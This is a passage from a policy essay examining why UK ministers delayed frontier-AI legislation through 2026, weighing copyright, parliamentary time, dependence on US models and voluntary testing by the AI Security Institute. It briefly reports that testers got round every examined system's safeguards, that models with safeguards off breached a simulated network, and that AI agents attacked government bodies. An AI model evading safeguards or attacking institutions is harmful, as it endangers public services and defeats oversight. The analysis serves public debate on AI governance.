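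The Guardian's report that month is better evidence about the bill because its sources inside the Labour Party contradicted the official line. They were anonymous, however, and the report also mentioned a fear that rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Pleasing Washington and attracting American investment were both reasons to delay the bill, so the delay isn't evidence of which mattered more.

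In spring 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill because ministers would not use it to protect artists and writers whose work AI companies copy for training. Ministers then planned to address copyright in the larger AI bill, which gave them a reason to take longer. By October 2026 Narayan was instead using copyright to argue that no bill was needed. Breese reports that Narayan called it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain under existing law, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

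John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model on its own or licensed material, and one that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit rather than a prohibition. A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that copyright law may discourage companies from training models in Britain but doesn't stop them from training models elsewhere and selling them to British customers. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

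A shortage of parliamentary time explains little by itself. The government largely sets the timetable, so when there is no time for a bill, it is usually because ministers preferred others. In October 2026 they did find time for AI, by amending a cybersecurity bill that was already in the Lords.

### What ministers did as the evidence grew

If a lack of knowledge had been the decisive reason for waiting, ministers should have become more willing to legislate as the institute learned more. Its first report on trends, in December 2025, found that leading models completed about half of beginner-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had also found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated network, which had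 no active defenders.

Breese describes reports that AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September 2026 peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

Ministers' language did change that autumn. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always ...". On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. He announced a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers were considering how to learn from near misses.

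A week later the government proposed its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy, health and drinking water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026) reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article against the clause. Smith argues that if a power company used a foreign model, officials could treat the developer as a critical supplier, inspect it, order tests and punish it for refusing. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament four days later, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported.

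The clause is a real step towards law, and roughly the kind that someone who sincerely thinks the science is immature should accept first. But it came three years after Sunak's speech, and it addresses AI through the security of essential services, whereas Labour had promised duties for the developers themselves.

On 6 December Reynolds ruled those out. He told the BBC that the UK could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and that no country could pass such a law on its own, Constantin reports. He thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

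Reynolds did not cite a lack of scientific knowledge as a reason. Labour's commitment to binding rules was strongest in June 2024, when the institute was seven months old, and weakest after three years of results. If immature science had been the main obstacle, the commitment should have grown as results came in, so that argument probably wasn't decisive for Labour. It may still have been decisive for Sunak, who lost office before anyone could test whether he would legislate once his condition was met.

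Much besides the evidence changed in this period. Britain had three prime ministers, with Andy Burnham in office by autumn 2026, and the United States changed presidents. A minister could also fairly say that understanding of the remedies has not matured, since we can know that a model can break into a network without knowing which safeguards would stop it. This would be a reason to leave particular safeguards out of a law, but not a right of access for government testers.

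### Dependence as a reason

Reynolds also said that much of the AI race was a contest between the United States and China. He argued that Britain depends on models made elsewhere, whose makers could withhold them. This is closer to the growth argument than to the competition argument, because Britain has no lead to lose. It is also close to what Dür calls structural power, since ministers were anticipating what companies might do.

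Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited in Smith's article, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain reached 7% without any law on frontier models, and the EU, with its AI Act, is only four percentage points higher. If a British law added the same four points, it would delay or withhold about one more release in 25. The effect could be larger, because the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so a company gives up much less by staying out of Britain.

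Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a release. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. The committee also uses growth as an argument for regulation. It estimates from OECD figures that AI might add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but says businesses and the public won't adopt it widely unless they trust it.

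### Was testing without a law enough?

Ministers can reasonably argue that they got most of what a law would have given them. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and in October it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because its staff work for the government, it partly avoids a problem Yew and Judge describe, in which safety tests establish industry as the technical authority. A developer that cooperates willingly may also show testers more than a developer that does only the legal minimum. If so, a law could leave officials knowing less, a fear The Guardian reported among them.

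Sunak founded the institute so that ministers could learn enough to legislate, but three years later some officials feared that legislation would endanger the institute. By that reasoning, no amount of evidence would justify a law, because the institute could keep gathering evidence only if there were no law.

Narayan defended putting expertise first with an example from 1833. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London, he recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Laws do need people who can enforce them, but Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter the mills. The institute has no similar right of entry. Narayan promised in the same speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

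The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. The best evidence that the system works would be cases in which a developer delayed or changed a model because the institute objected. By Narayan's account, ministers spent several weeks in autumn 2026 negotiating with the companies and the American government to keep the institute's access.
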